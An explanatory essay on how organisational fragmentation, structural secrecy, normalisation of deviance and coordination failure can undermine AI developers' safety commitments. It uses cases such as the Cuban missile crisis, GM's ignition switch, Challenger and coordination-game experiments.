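# Organisational fragmentation and the reliability of AI safety commitments

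## Why an institution is not a single decision-maker

A person who makes a promise knows about it and controls the actions needed to keep it. In a government or a large company, the official who makes the announcement, the engineers who would do the work and the managers who hold the budget are different people, with different information and different superiors. Most readers nevertheless treat the institution as a unitary actor, as if it were one person with one set of beliefs and aims. When a newspaper reports that a company has promised to test its AI models before release, or that Washington has decided to restrict them, they infer that they now know what will happen.

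A unit is a part of an institution with its own tasks, information and superiors, such as an agency, a department or a product team. Fragmentation means that more than one unit is responsible for the same matter, so what the institution does depends on how those units coordinate. The term implies no fault, since legislators may give a matter to two agencies because they want both to examine it.

A safety commitment is a public statement that an institution will do something, or refrain from something, to reduce risk from AI. Some commitments are voluntary, such as a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A company is held to a voluntary commitment mainly by concern for its reputation, and its managers can usually rewrite the commitment. A contractual commitment is made to another party, such as a government customer, who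 can sue or end the contract. A legal commitment restates a duty under statute or regulation, which a court or regulator can enforce. The type of commitment also affects who inside the institution tracks it. Company lawyers routinely track contracts and statutes, but no one may be responsible for tracking a sentence in a blog post.

### Three explanations of one blockade

The classic treatment of the unitary-actor assumption comes from the study of foreign policy. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) sets out three models for explaining the US naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, each with different assumptions about who was acting. Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971). The undisputed facts are few. American intelligence found Soviet missile sites on the island, and after a week of secret deliberation President Kennedy announced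 a "quarantine" on shipments of offensive weapons.

Model I, the rational actor model, is an explicit version of the newspaper reader's inference. In this model, a nation has one set of goals, one list of alternatives and one estimate of each alternative's consequences, and it chooses the alternative that ranks highest. Kennedy's advisers, the ExCom, considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, invasion, a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. An invasion would have pitted American troops against 20,000 Soviet troops. An air strike would have killed Russians and might have missed some missiles. The blockade was a middle course between inaction and attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev, used American naval superiority in the Caribbean and kept stronger measures in reserve. Under Model I, this explanation is complete because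 it shows why the blockade was the best way to achieve the nation's goals.

In Model II, a government is a group of large organisations with standard procedures rather than a single decision-maker, and what looks like a choice is mostly their output. Allison argued that leaders can disturb that output but cannot really control it. Organisational routines and disputes affected when the missiles in Cuba were discovered. A CIA agent saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but his report reached headquarters on 21 September, two days after the intelligence chiefs had met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 reconnaissance plane over western Cuba. The successful flight came ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were disputing whose pilots should fly it. Kennedy thought that a discovery one week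 later would have led to a less prudent choice.

Organisations also produced the list of options. Most of the ExCom at first favoured the air strike. Air Force planners, who already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, drew up an attack of as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, depots and airports. They dismissed anything smaller, arguing that the missiles were "mobile". On 21 October Kennedy asked again about a surgical strike, and the responsible general told him that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. In the second week civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days. The small strike then became a serious option, but the blockade had already begun.

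The Navy was responsible for carrying out the blockade and had its own plan. Kennedy ordered the line moved closer to Cuba to give Soviet leaders more time to think. Allison inferred from the reported positions of ships that the Navy had not moved it, though he admitted that any such reconstruction was somewhat speculative. When Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the chief of naval operations what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo, the admiral waved the Navy regulations manual in McNamara's face.

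In Model III, even the top leaders do not act as one body. Officials with unequal power, each responsible for a different part of the government, bargain with one another, and the result may be something that none of them intended. A Model III explanation of the blockade has to show who wanted what and who prevailed. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) reviews the material in Allison's book that bears on this: Republican criticism and the administration's anxiety before the congressional elections, McNamara's relatively dovish initial position even though many of his officers were hawks, and former secretary of state Dean Acheson's failed attempt to persuade the president to order an air strike.

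An investigator would look for a different explanation of a broken promise about AI under each model. Under Model I, they would look for the company's real aim. Under Model II, they would ask which routine nobody had changed, and under Model III, they would ask which executive had lost the argument.

### What the critics dispute and what survives

Bendor and Hammond admired Allison's ambition but thought that his models needed rebuilding. They complained that he had made the rational actor too weak to test it fairly. His rational nation seems to pursue one main goal, decides once, faces no uncertainty and, in the formal statement of the model, ignores how an opponent will respond. In the small game they offer as a counter-example, the Soviet Union does better not to install missiles in Cuba if the United States inspects intensively. But if the Soviet Union holds back, the United States does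 better to inspect casually, which costs less. Casual inspection makes installing missiles attractive again, and that makes intensive inspection worthwhile. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random, with set probabilities. A unified company or ministry can likewise look erratic from outside, so erratic conduct alone is poor evidence of internal division.

Allison also assumed that simple routines produce simple, predictable behaviour. As a matter of logic they need not. Bendor and Hammond take the rule

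x(t+1) = 3.7 · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

in which each decision depends only on the one before. Starting from 0.4, the rule yields 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and so on, a series that looks random although chance plays no part in it. They do not claim that any agency follows this equation. Their point is that an observer who knows an organisation's rules may still be unable to predict what it will do, and the difficulty grows when several rules apply to one case and nobody outside knows which will take priority.

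Dividing work among people with limited abilities does not always make an institution less capable. In the Navy's Polaris missile programme, several teams worked independently on the same key component, which would look wasteful on an organisation chart. But if each of n teams succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams with even odds, that is seven in eight. Routines can also be useful, since without them Kennedy would have had no blockade to order during the Cuban missile crisis.

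Allison's Model III drew the harshest criticism. One objection is that a president has little reason to bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. Subordinates may have allies in Congress or know things the president does not, but Allison mentioned both possibilities and built little on either. He also said almost nothing about how the shape of a hierarchy affects results, and he admitted so many factors, down to each official's personality and personal debts, that hardly any event could count against the model. The Cuban missile crisis, his own case, fits the model badly. Bendor and Hammond found little coalition-building or difference-splitting in the ExCom, and the blockade seems to have been the option Kennedy preferred. Advisers who shared a goal may simply have disagreed about what would work. Bernstein's review of the revised 1999 edition, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S.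 Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), concluded that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems.

Much of Allison's account survives this criticism. Bendor and Hammond accept that it is useful to analyse a government as many actors, provided the analyst states whether those actors share goals, how well they reason and how much they know. They add a point that Allison underplayed: even people with identical goals and perfect judgement have to work out who should tell what to whom, which is itself a hard problem. Allison's claim about routines also holds in a weaker form, because what an organisation has prepared limits what its leaders can order at short notice. But it is a mistake to read a power struggle into every inconsistency.

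### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) give a more exact account of how a subordinate can prevail over a superior without bargaining. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects. The projects look alike at first, and for each person at least one would be very bad. Each can make an effort to find out which is which, and the superior succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e.

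A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If she has not and the subordinate has, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could land her with something worse. She can do so with some confidence as long as their interests overlap: his favourite project gives her, on average, a fraction α of the value B that she would get from her own. Her expected payoff is therefore

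E · B + (1 − E) · e · α · B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost to her of becoming informed. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) · e.

A company's directors have the formal right to approve the annual report, but Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to rubber-stamp it for lack of time. Suppose the directors inform themselves properly on one matter in five and the managers, independently, on four in five. The directors then decide 20 per cent of matters and the managers 64 per cent, though the minutes show the board's approval in both cases. On the remaining 16 per cent, nobody knows enough to propose anything.

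Overload makes this worse, because a superior with formal authority over many matters has little time to study each. Urgency does too. One benefit is that subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. A chief executive who signs a safety commitment exercises formal authority, but whether the promised tests take place, and whether they are any good, may depend on a team leader whose estimates the chief executive cannot check.

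The air strike Kennedy considered shows that a leader's attention alone may not solve this problem. He had the authority to order a small strike and questioned the general in person, but the answer still came from the Air Force. The strike became an option again only when people outside the Air Force redid the analysis.

### Five reasons for a broken commitment

Suppose a developer announces that outside testers will have thirty days with every new model before release, and a model then goes on sale without them. Any of the following could be true:

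- The responsible unit did not know. The product team had never heard of the promise, or did not realise that its update counted as a new model. Where division of labour and hierarchy produce such ignorance without anyone hiding anything, the sociologist Diane Vaughan speaks of structural secrecy.
- The unit could not do it. It had no secure way of giving outsiders access, and no budget to build one.
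- The unit would not do it. Its managers, who answer for launch dates, regarded the promise as somebody else's business.
- Someone overruled the commitment later.
- The speaker never meant it.

Ignorance, inability and refusal are fragmentation in the strict sense, because one unit made the commitment and another had to carry it out. Overruling is harder to classify. If the sales department sets aside a commitment the safety department announced, that is also fragmentation. But if the board that made a promise withdraws it after seeing new evidence, the board has changed its mind. And if a court strikes the policy down, the separation of powers is working as intended.

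Insincerity does not require a divided organisation, since one person can lie. Outsiders can easily confuse it with decoupling, a separation of stated policy from practice that can last for years without anyone lying. The two can also combine, as when an executive who does not want a promise kept assigns it to a unit he knows is too weak to keep it, then blames poor communication. A claim that one part of an organisation did not know what another had promised therefore needs evidence. The remedy also depends on the cause. Telling staff about a promise will fix their ignorance of it, and more money may fix a unit's inability to keep it, but neither will do much about a manager whose pay depends on ignoring it.

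### The scale of fragmentation in Washington

The US federal government gives some idea of how widespread divided responsibility can be. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported every year since 2011 on duplication, overlap and fragmentation. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (May 2026) counts 2,148 matters for Congress and recommendations to agencies over that period. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had carried out 1,538 of them. The other 610 remained open, 124 with partial action and 486 with none. Of the matters for Congress, 57 per cent were still open, compared with 26 per cent of the recommendations to agencies.

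Not all 610 cases concern fragmentation, because the same series also covers ways to save money or raise revenue. Of the 38 new topics in 2026, only 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation. The other 21 include topics such as the tax compliance of investors who move to Puerto Rico. GAO describes the headline benefit of $774.3 billion as a rough estimate from sources with different periods, data and methods. The largest example it gives, about $169.8 billion, comes from a change in how federal officials set spending limits for Medicaid demonstration projects, which has little to do with units failing to coordinate. In a smaller but more relevant example, the Missile Defense Agency agreed to leave the development of operational satellite constellations to the Space Development Agency, saving about $3.8 billion.

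The Department of Health and Human Services runs two preparedness programmes for public health emergencies, one for state and local health departments and one for hospitals. Before 2020 it had formal mechanisms for coordinating them, but by February 2026 it had none. The White House budget office has been required since 2011 to compile an inventory of all federal programmes. The inventory covers more than 2,600 programmes, but it omits several areas, including defence and foreign assistance, and does not fully meet 13 of 20 statutory requirements.

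Thirteen US federal agencies, including the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, work to counter scams. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) accepts that a large or complex problem may call for several agencies, but it found that they had no government-wide strategy and did not work together to collect data on how common scams are. GAO recommended that the FBI lead the work on a strategy and that the agencies produce a single estimate of the number of people affected. Until they do, an official who promised that the government would halve the number of victims would be speaking for thirteen agencies that have no shared plan and no agreed estimate of that number.

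## How information stays in the unit where it arises

Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that nobody in a large organisation can weigh everything that bears on its overall aim. Managers therefore divide the task and give each unit a sub-goal, a narrower aim that serves the larger one and that a few people can pursue. A hospital's pharmacy, for example, works to dispense the right drug on time, which serves the hospital's aim of making patients well. People who spend years on a sub-goal tend to judge events by it and are slower to notice what falls outside it.

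### From a divided task to a confident statement

In the earlier example, a developer promised outside testers thirty days with every new model. The policy team, which wrote the promise, speaks of "new models", while the product team, whose sub-goal is to ship improvements on schedule, speaks of "updates". The product team then retrains a system that is already on sale, and it becomes much better at breaking into other computers. The team records the change as an update because the product has kept its name and the release form has a box for updates. No one has hidden anything, but the outside testers never hear of the change because the promise covers new models and none was recorded.

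James March and Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations* (1958) that members of an organisation can easily pass on information that fits its vocabulary and established categories, but have trouble passing on information that does not. An engineer who suspects that an update is different from the last one has no established category for her suspicion. She would have to write to somebody in another team, whose job she may not know, about a worry she cannot yet prove.

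Information that does move up the hierarchy usually moves as a summary. March and Simon use the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Suppose five teams each check one part of a system, and each is 90 per cent sure that its part is safe. Each reports "passed". An executive sees five passes on one page, but if the teams' errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The executive cannot work this out from the page, because it does not show how sure each team was.

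March and Simon also saw that this gives power to whoever writes the summary, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole later called real authority. A spokesperson who assures a regulator that every new model has gone to outside testers depends on such summaries and may never learn the one fact that contradicts her. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" covers the whole sequence. She developed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle lost in 1986.

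Units may also slant their reports on purpose. In an economic model by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, self-interested division managers hold information about local conditions and share it through cheap talk, messages that they can send freely and the receiver cannot check. As the divisions' need to coordinate grows, the managers communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters. A manager who expects headquarters to compromise between the divisions has a reason to exaggerate. To headquarters, a slanted report looks the same as an innocently simplified one, but an investigator can sometimes tell them apart by asking whether the omissions favoured the unit that made them.

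### Who writes to whom in a large firm

Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013), in *Discretion Within Constraint*, measured how closely communication follows the organisation chart. They studied BigCo, their name for a large information technology company with 29 product divisions. BigCo gave them the senders, recipients and times of the internal email of 30,328 employees from September to December 2006, but removed the text. It also gave them each employee's business unit, job function, salary band and office.

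The researchers discarded mass mailings, blind copies and exchanges with administrative assistants, which cut 114 million records to 13 million. They then drew a subsample of 15,240 people to match the firm's American workforce more closely. Those people form about 116 million possible pairs, and fewer than one pair in 200 exchanged any email at all. For each pair the researchers estimated the expected number of emails with a model of the form

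E(emails) = exp(β₁ · same unit + β₂ · same function + β₃ · same office + …)

where the remaining terms account for distance, salary band, gender, how much email each person handles and other differences. Because the terms sit inside an exponential, each shared affiliation multiplies the rate.

Two people in the same business unit exchanged 6.18 times as many emails as an otherwise similar pair in different units. Sharing a job function, such as finance or marketing, multiplied the rate by 2.13, and sharing a specialism within that function multiplied it by a further 3.22. Two people in the same office exchanged 8.61 times as many emails as a pair at the average distance of 1,026 miles, and 5.53 times as many as a pair 100 miles apart. If these effects multiply together, as they do in the model, colleagues who share a unit, a function and an office exchange about 113 times as many emails as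 a pair in different units and functions at the average distance.

About two in five of the pairs who exchanged email, however, worked in different business units. The other 59 per cent shared a unit, compared with 17 per cent of all possible pairs. The study also does not show that unit boundaries caused the lack of email between units. Managers put people into one unit because they expect them to need one another, so much of the missing email may have been unnecessary. The study covers only one firm, twenty years ago, and has no record of meetings or telephone calls.

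The study's larger limitation is that the researchers could not see what the messages were about. Kleinbaum and colleagues plausibly expect messages between units to be occasional and tied to a particular task, with the sender writing to whichever colleague she happens to know. That works when she knows what she needs, but if nobody has yet recognised that a fact is important, she has no reason to write about it and no obvious person to write to.

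### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the key turned too easily in the ignition. GM admitted that the switch had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The company asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* records that his team held more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents.

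A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key in GM's Cobalt from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stall, the steering and the brakes from the time the car went into production. But Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory also disabled the airbags. The table shows how this knowledge was spread.

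| Who | What they knew | Why it did not join the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the switch | The switch was far below GM's own specification, and a stronger one replaced it from 2006 | He kept the old part number and later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch |
| Engineers handling stall complaints, 2004–05 | The key slipped easily into Accessory and the car stalled | They did not know that this disabled the airbags |
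| Staff looking into airbag failures, from 2007 | Airbags were failing to deploy in Cobalt crashes | They did not make full use of GM's own databases, and the unchanged part number suggested that every model year had the same switch |
| A Wisconsin state trooper and researchers at Indiana University, by 2007 | A key in Accessory disabled the airbags | They worked outside GM |

Company lawyers began to see accidents and claims relating to the switch in early 2006, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's review of Valukas's findings. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that top executives, including Mary Barra, who became chief executive in 2014, knew few details.

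GM engineers treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, so the problem got far less attention inside the company, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. Several committees debated whether any fix was cost-effective, which is a reasonable question to ask about an inconvenience. Valukas attributed that focus on cost to their failure to recognise a safety defect. In February 2005 GM sent dealers, but not car owners, a notice that correctly described the low turning force and the risk of a stall. It suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains.

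GM had foreseen that specialists might miss how one part of a car affects another, so its Vehicle and Process Integration Review (VAPIR) committee drew members from across the vehicle's systems to look for such effects (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). On 1 March 2005 the committee received a presentation on the stalls with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. If anyone had asked which other systems depend on the position of the key, the answer would have included the airbags, and the stalls would have become a safety matter nine years before the recall. Nobody did, probably because the problem reached the committee as a question about cost.

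A new part number would have supplied a second link. After the engineer authorised the stronger switch in 2006, accident data for the later cars looked markedly different from those for the earlier ones. Investigators couldn't explain the difference for years because the records listed both switches under the same part number. They learned of the change only in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer dismantled and compared switches from different years. GM eventually set out the chain of causes on a single slide, published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014). It lists the weight of the keys, the driver's knee, turning force that may be below specification, and airbags that do not deploy unless the ignition is in Run. The slide covers 709,741 vehicles and 23 alleged airbag failures, and lists a remedy cost of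 $14.2 million to $37.7 million.

Structural secrecy does not explain the whole delay. The engineer's false statement that he had never changed the switch was an individual act, whatever his motive. Ignorance is also a good explanation for GM's inaction in 2005 but a poor one for 2012. By 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be to blame, and the company's outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. The investigation still languished, and after the discovery in 2013 GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. MPR News describes a habit known in the company as the "GM nod", in which people at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing.

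Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), but GM commissioned the inquiry and his law firm already worked for GM. In a letter to him, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges and accused him of leaving out material showing that GM's senior management regarded stalling as a safety defect. Clarence Ditlow, the group's director, pointed out in Time that carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling between 1966 and 2013. His argument is hard to dismiss, because an engineer who did not know how the airbags were wired could still see, without information from another unit, that a car which stalls at speed and loses its power steering is dangerous.

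Cost pressure is another possible explanation for the label. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* noted that documents supplied to Congress indicated a repair in 2005 would have cost 57 cents. Valukas found no employee who had explicitly traded safety against cost, but he described "tremendous cost pressure" and did not rule out that it had influenced how the company handled the switch. Cost pressure and structural secrecy can work together here, because engineers who are short of money have little reason to look for facts that would make a problem more expensive to fix.

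### The hindsight objection

Someone who already knows the answer can search 41 million documents and find the few that point to it. GM's engineers in 2005 did not know the answer, and facts that appear connected in a report written after thirteen deaths may have looked unrelated to them. Nobody writes such reports about cases where scattered facts turned out not to matter.

The GM case helps test the objection because people outside the company connected the facts at the time, using evidence then available. After a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin in 2006, a state trooper named Young traced the problem to the ignition. According to the Lincoln Daily News, he shared his findings with a team from Indiana University that was investigating the crash for NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The team searched NHTSA's database, found at least six complaints about the switch cutting off the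 engine, and included in its report a service bulletin that GM had sent to dealers. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Valukas's judgement that the outsiders had reached "the correct answer that GM engineers did not accept until January 2014".

The outsiders needed no special access to GM. They probably succeeded because they were trying to explain a crash, while GM's engineers had started from a complaint about stalling and considered what a fix would cost. The link between the switch and the airbags was therefore not visible only in hindsight. But even when someone does connect the facts, little may follow. NHTSA had the answer in its files about seven years before the recall.

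The objection is stronger against some other famous cases. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators faced contradictory instrument readings, a combination nobody had trained them for. The relevant information existed somewhere in the plant but, unlike the trooper in the Cobalt case, no one appears to have put it together in time.

### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

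On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They told NASA officials by teleconference that freezing weather might stop the rubber O-ring seals in the boosters from working. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

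Before the Challenger launch, the warning reached people with the authority to act on it, but Vaughan argues that its meaning had already changed. Engineers had recorded erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle came home safely the erosion looked more acceptable. Eventually the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted a launch to go ahead to those who wanted to stop it. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to count as normal because it has repeatedly done no visible harm. It does not require bad faith, and the managers who approved the launch believed that it was safe. A warning can therefore pass between all the relevant units and still have no effect, because the risk it describes has already been classed as acceptable.

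In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues applied the idea to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They draw four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failure. The first is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. The second is false assurance from prior success, where people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The third is structural secrecy, and the fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as a regulator and the industry it supervises grow used to working together.

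Their example of weakened oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, after a software system called MCAS responded to false readings by pushing the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable as it was made. Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. According to a congressional investigation, some FAA engineers objected to the certification process and their managers overrode them.

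Barkett and colleagues say that in all three of their historical cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, people inside raised concerns through the proper channels and superiors overruled them. This is good evidence for production pressure and false assurance, but weaker evidence for structural secrecy, since a manager who overrules a warning has received it. The distinction matters when judging a safety commitment because leaders who learn of a danger they didn't know about may act quite differently from leaders who already knew and had stopped worrying.

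### Evidence from AI developers

Barkett and colleagues' argument about AI companies has the same limitation. They argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different incentives and information, so a researcher's concern may never influence the decision to release a model. They cite the public departures of safety researchers who said that their employers had put products first. But these researchers usually complain that the leaders chose wrongly, and seldom that the leaders had not heard their concerns. The argument about red teams, the people who attack a system to find its faults, is more relevant. A red team may document a finding but have no power to change the outcome.

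For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI systems for harm to users, a practice known as red-teaming, or who work closely with those testers. The participants, recruited through professional and social networks and then by referral, included in-house and outsourced testers, engineers, product managers and university researchers. Ren and colleagues found that some testers are marginalised, that subtler risks to vulnerable users go unnoticed until a product is on the market, and that testing often proceeds without research on the users. They trace these problems partly to resistance and inertia within organisations, and they report that competing priorities and the allocation of resources and tasks affect how well red-teaming works.

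The finding about vulnerable users fits the mechanism well. The people who would recognise the harm are outside the company, the testers have not studied them, and the first good report arrives after release. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier supporting research. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan found that AI projects often confine experts in the relevant field to collecting data and give them little say in design or decisions. Ali and colleagues found that reorganising teams disrupts institutional memory and the relationships on which ethics work depends. After a reorganisation, a company can lose a fact it once had because the two people who used to discuss it now work in different places.

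The study cannot show how common any of this is. More than half of the participants had done red-teaming for less than a year. The paper's breakdown of where they worked covers only 15 people, six in technology companies and five in universities. An inexperienced tester may also not know what happens to her findings after she submits them, and could mistake a decision against her for a lack of response.

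Barkett and colleagues call their work conceptual and preliminary. They accept that the pattern they see is equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and that the full record of normalised deviance exists only after a disaster. They chose cases that investigators had documented thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often the same conditions lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But that review set out to collect research on the normalisation of deviance, so it provides little evidence about organisations where nobody had looked for it.

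They do propose a test that can be run before an accident happens. Researchers would collect every version of the developers' safety frameworks and related documents, code each revision as stricter or more permissive, and compare its date with those of safety incidents and rivals' releases. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or more demanding. If deviance is becoming normal, the wording should loosen over time and the changes should follow competitive events. Researchers could then add former employees' accounts to the timeline to see whether they independently describe the same drift.

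Such a test would show whether standards had slipped, but it would leave structural secrecy largely unexamined, because a published framework does not show who inside the company knew what. An investigator would need dated internal records showing when a red team logged a finding, what category it received, who read the summary, and whether the finding reached the person who approved the release before they signed. Courts and official inquiries can demand such records, and GM opened its own to Valukas. BigCo gave outside academics its email records when no problem was known, after removing the text and encrypting the names. An AI developer could share its log of safety findings in the same way.

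## Why units fail to coordinate, with and without a shared goal

Units that share all their information can still fail to act together. Each must decide how much work to put in before it knows what the others will do, and its best choice depends on what it expects them to do. Economists isolate this problem with coordination games, in which the players' interests do not conflict and any failure comes from their uncertainty about each other's choices.

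### A game in which everyone wants the same thing

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the first experiments with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others choose, and then receives, in dollars,

payoff = 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

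Each step of effort costs the player 10 cents, and each step in the group's lowest effort pays every player 20 cents. Each player also receives a fixed 60 cents. If all choose 7, each earns 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60 = $1.30, and if all choose 1, each earns 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 = $0.70.

Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. When everyone else chooses 7, a player who drops to 6 saves 10 cents on effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum falls. When everyone else chooses 1, a player who moves up to 2 pays 10 cents more without raising the minimum. The five levels in between are equilibria for the same reason. Every player would like the group to settle on 7, and they can all see this from the payoff table.

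Choosing 7 is risky, because a player who does so earns only 10 cents if someone else chooses 1. To simplify, suppose that people choose either 7 or 1, and let q be the chance that all the others choose 7. Choosing 7 then pays 1.30q + 0.10(1 − q) on average, which is more than the guaranteed 70 cents from choosing 1 only if q is above one half. With a single partner, 7 is the better choice if the player thinks the partner is more likely than not to choose it. In a group of fifteen, where the fourteen others choose independently, each of them must be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7. A player who thinks each colleague is 90 per cent likely to choose 7 should choose 1, because the chance that all fourteen choose 7 is only 23 per cent.

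*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment in which undergraduates at Texas A&M University could not talk to one another and normally learned only their group's lowest effort after each round. In groups of 14 to 16, their choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent had reached the lowest possible effort.

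The experimenters then made effort free. Immediately, 84 per cent of the players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the experimenters brought back the 10-cent cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. The players evidently understood the game. Crawford blames strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what other people will choose rather than about the facts. The drop also suggests that a run of good results does not by itself keep a large group's effort high once the cost returns.

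Some of the same students went on to play in pairs, with the original payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort drifted without a clear trend. A small group was therefore not enough, and players also had to expect to meet the same partner again. Crawford thinks players in the fixed pairs, unlike the rest, chose partly to influence what their partner would do next.

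*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments of this kind. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

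### Growing a group slowly

These results don't explain how firms with thousands of staff manage to coordinate. Weber suspected that they can because most started small, and a founding pair that works well together can pass its habits on to newcomers one at a time.

He tested this with groups of twelve students and payoffs 40 cents lower than in the original game. In five control sessions, all twelve played from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In twelve other sessions, two students played first and the rest joined on a fixed schedule, nearly always one at a time, over 22 rounds. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In the other three, newcomers had waited in another room.

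Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers reached full size with everyone still choosing 7, which no control group did. Two more held a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds at full size. Three others had already fallen to a minimum of 1 when the twelfth player joined, and the last fell to 1 soon afterwards. In one of the groups that failed, players came to expect the minimum to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their effort in advance. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were at a minimum of 1 by the time they had eight members.

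The experiment was small. If each group counts as one observation, chance alone would produce as large an advantage over the control groups nearly one time in ten. The contrast between informed and uninformed newcomers is a little stronger, and it is relevant to a company that doubles its staff in a year. New employees who have never seen colleagues delay a product for a safety test have no particular reason to expect it, and longer-serving employees know this.

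Weber also let four participants act as managers and decide how fast their group should grow. All four grew it too fast at first, and effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with groups of twelve whose minimum effort levels were 6 and 7. Weber offers no similar method for a group that is already large and stuck at low effort.

### A release as safe as its least careful team

Suppose eight teams at an AI developer hold copies of a new model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company has promised to keep them secure. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy, so the weights are only as secure as the least careful team keeps them, and extra care by the other seven is wasted. Proper precautions take time that each team could spend on its other work.

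A team leader in this position may sincerely want the weights to be safe. If she thinks each of the other seven teams is 90 per cent likely to do the job fully, the chance that they all will is 48 per cent. Under the experiment's payoffs, that is slightly too low to justify doing the full job herself, so she does the minimum. The other leaders can reason in the same way. If they do, the promise fails even though no one opposed it, everyone knew about it and every team had the means to keep it. Asking the leaders whether they support the promise would not reveal the problem.

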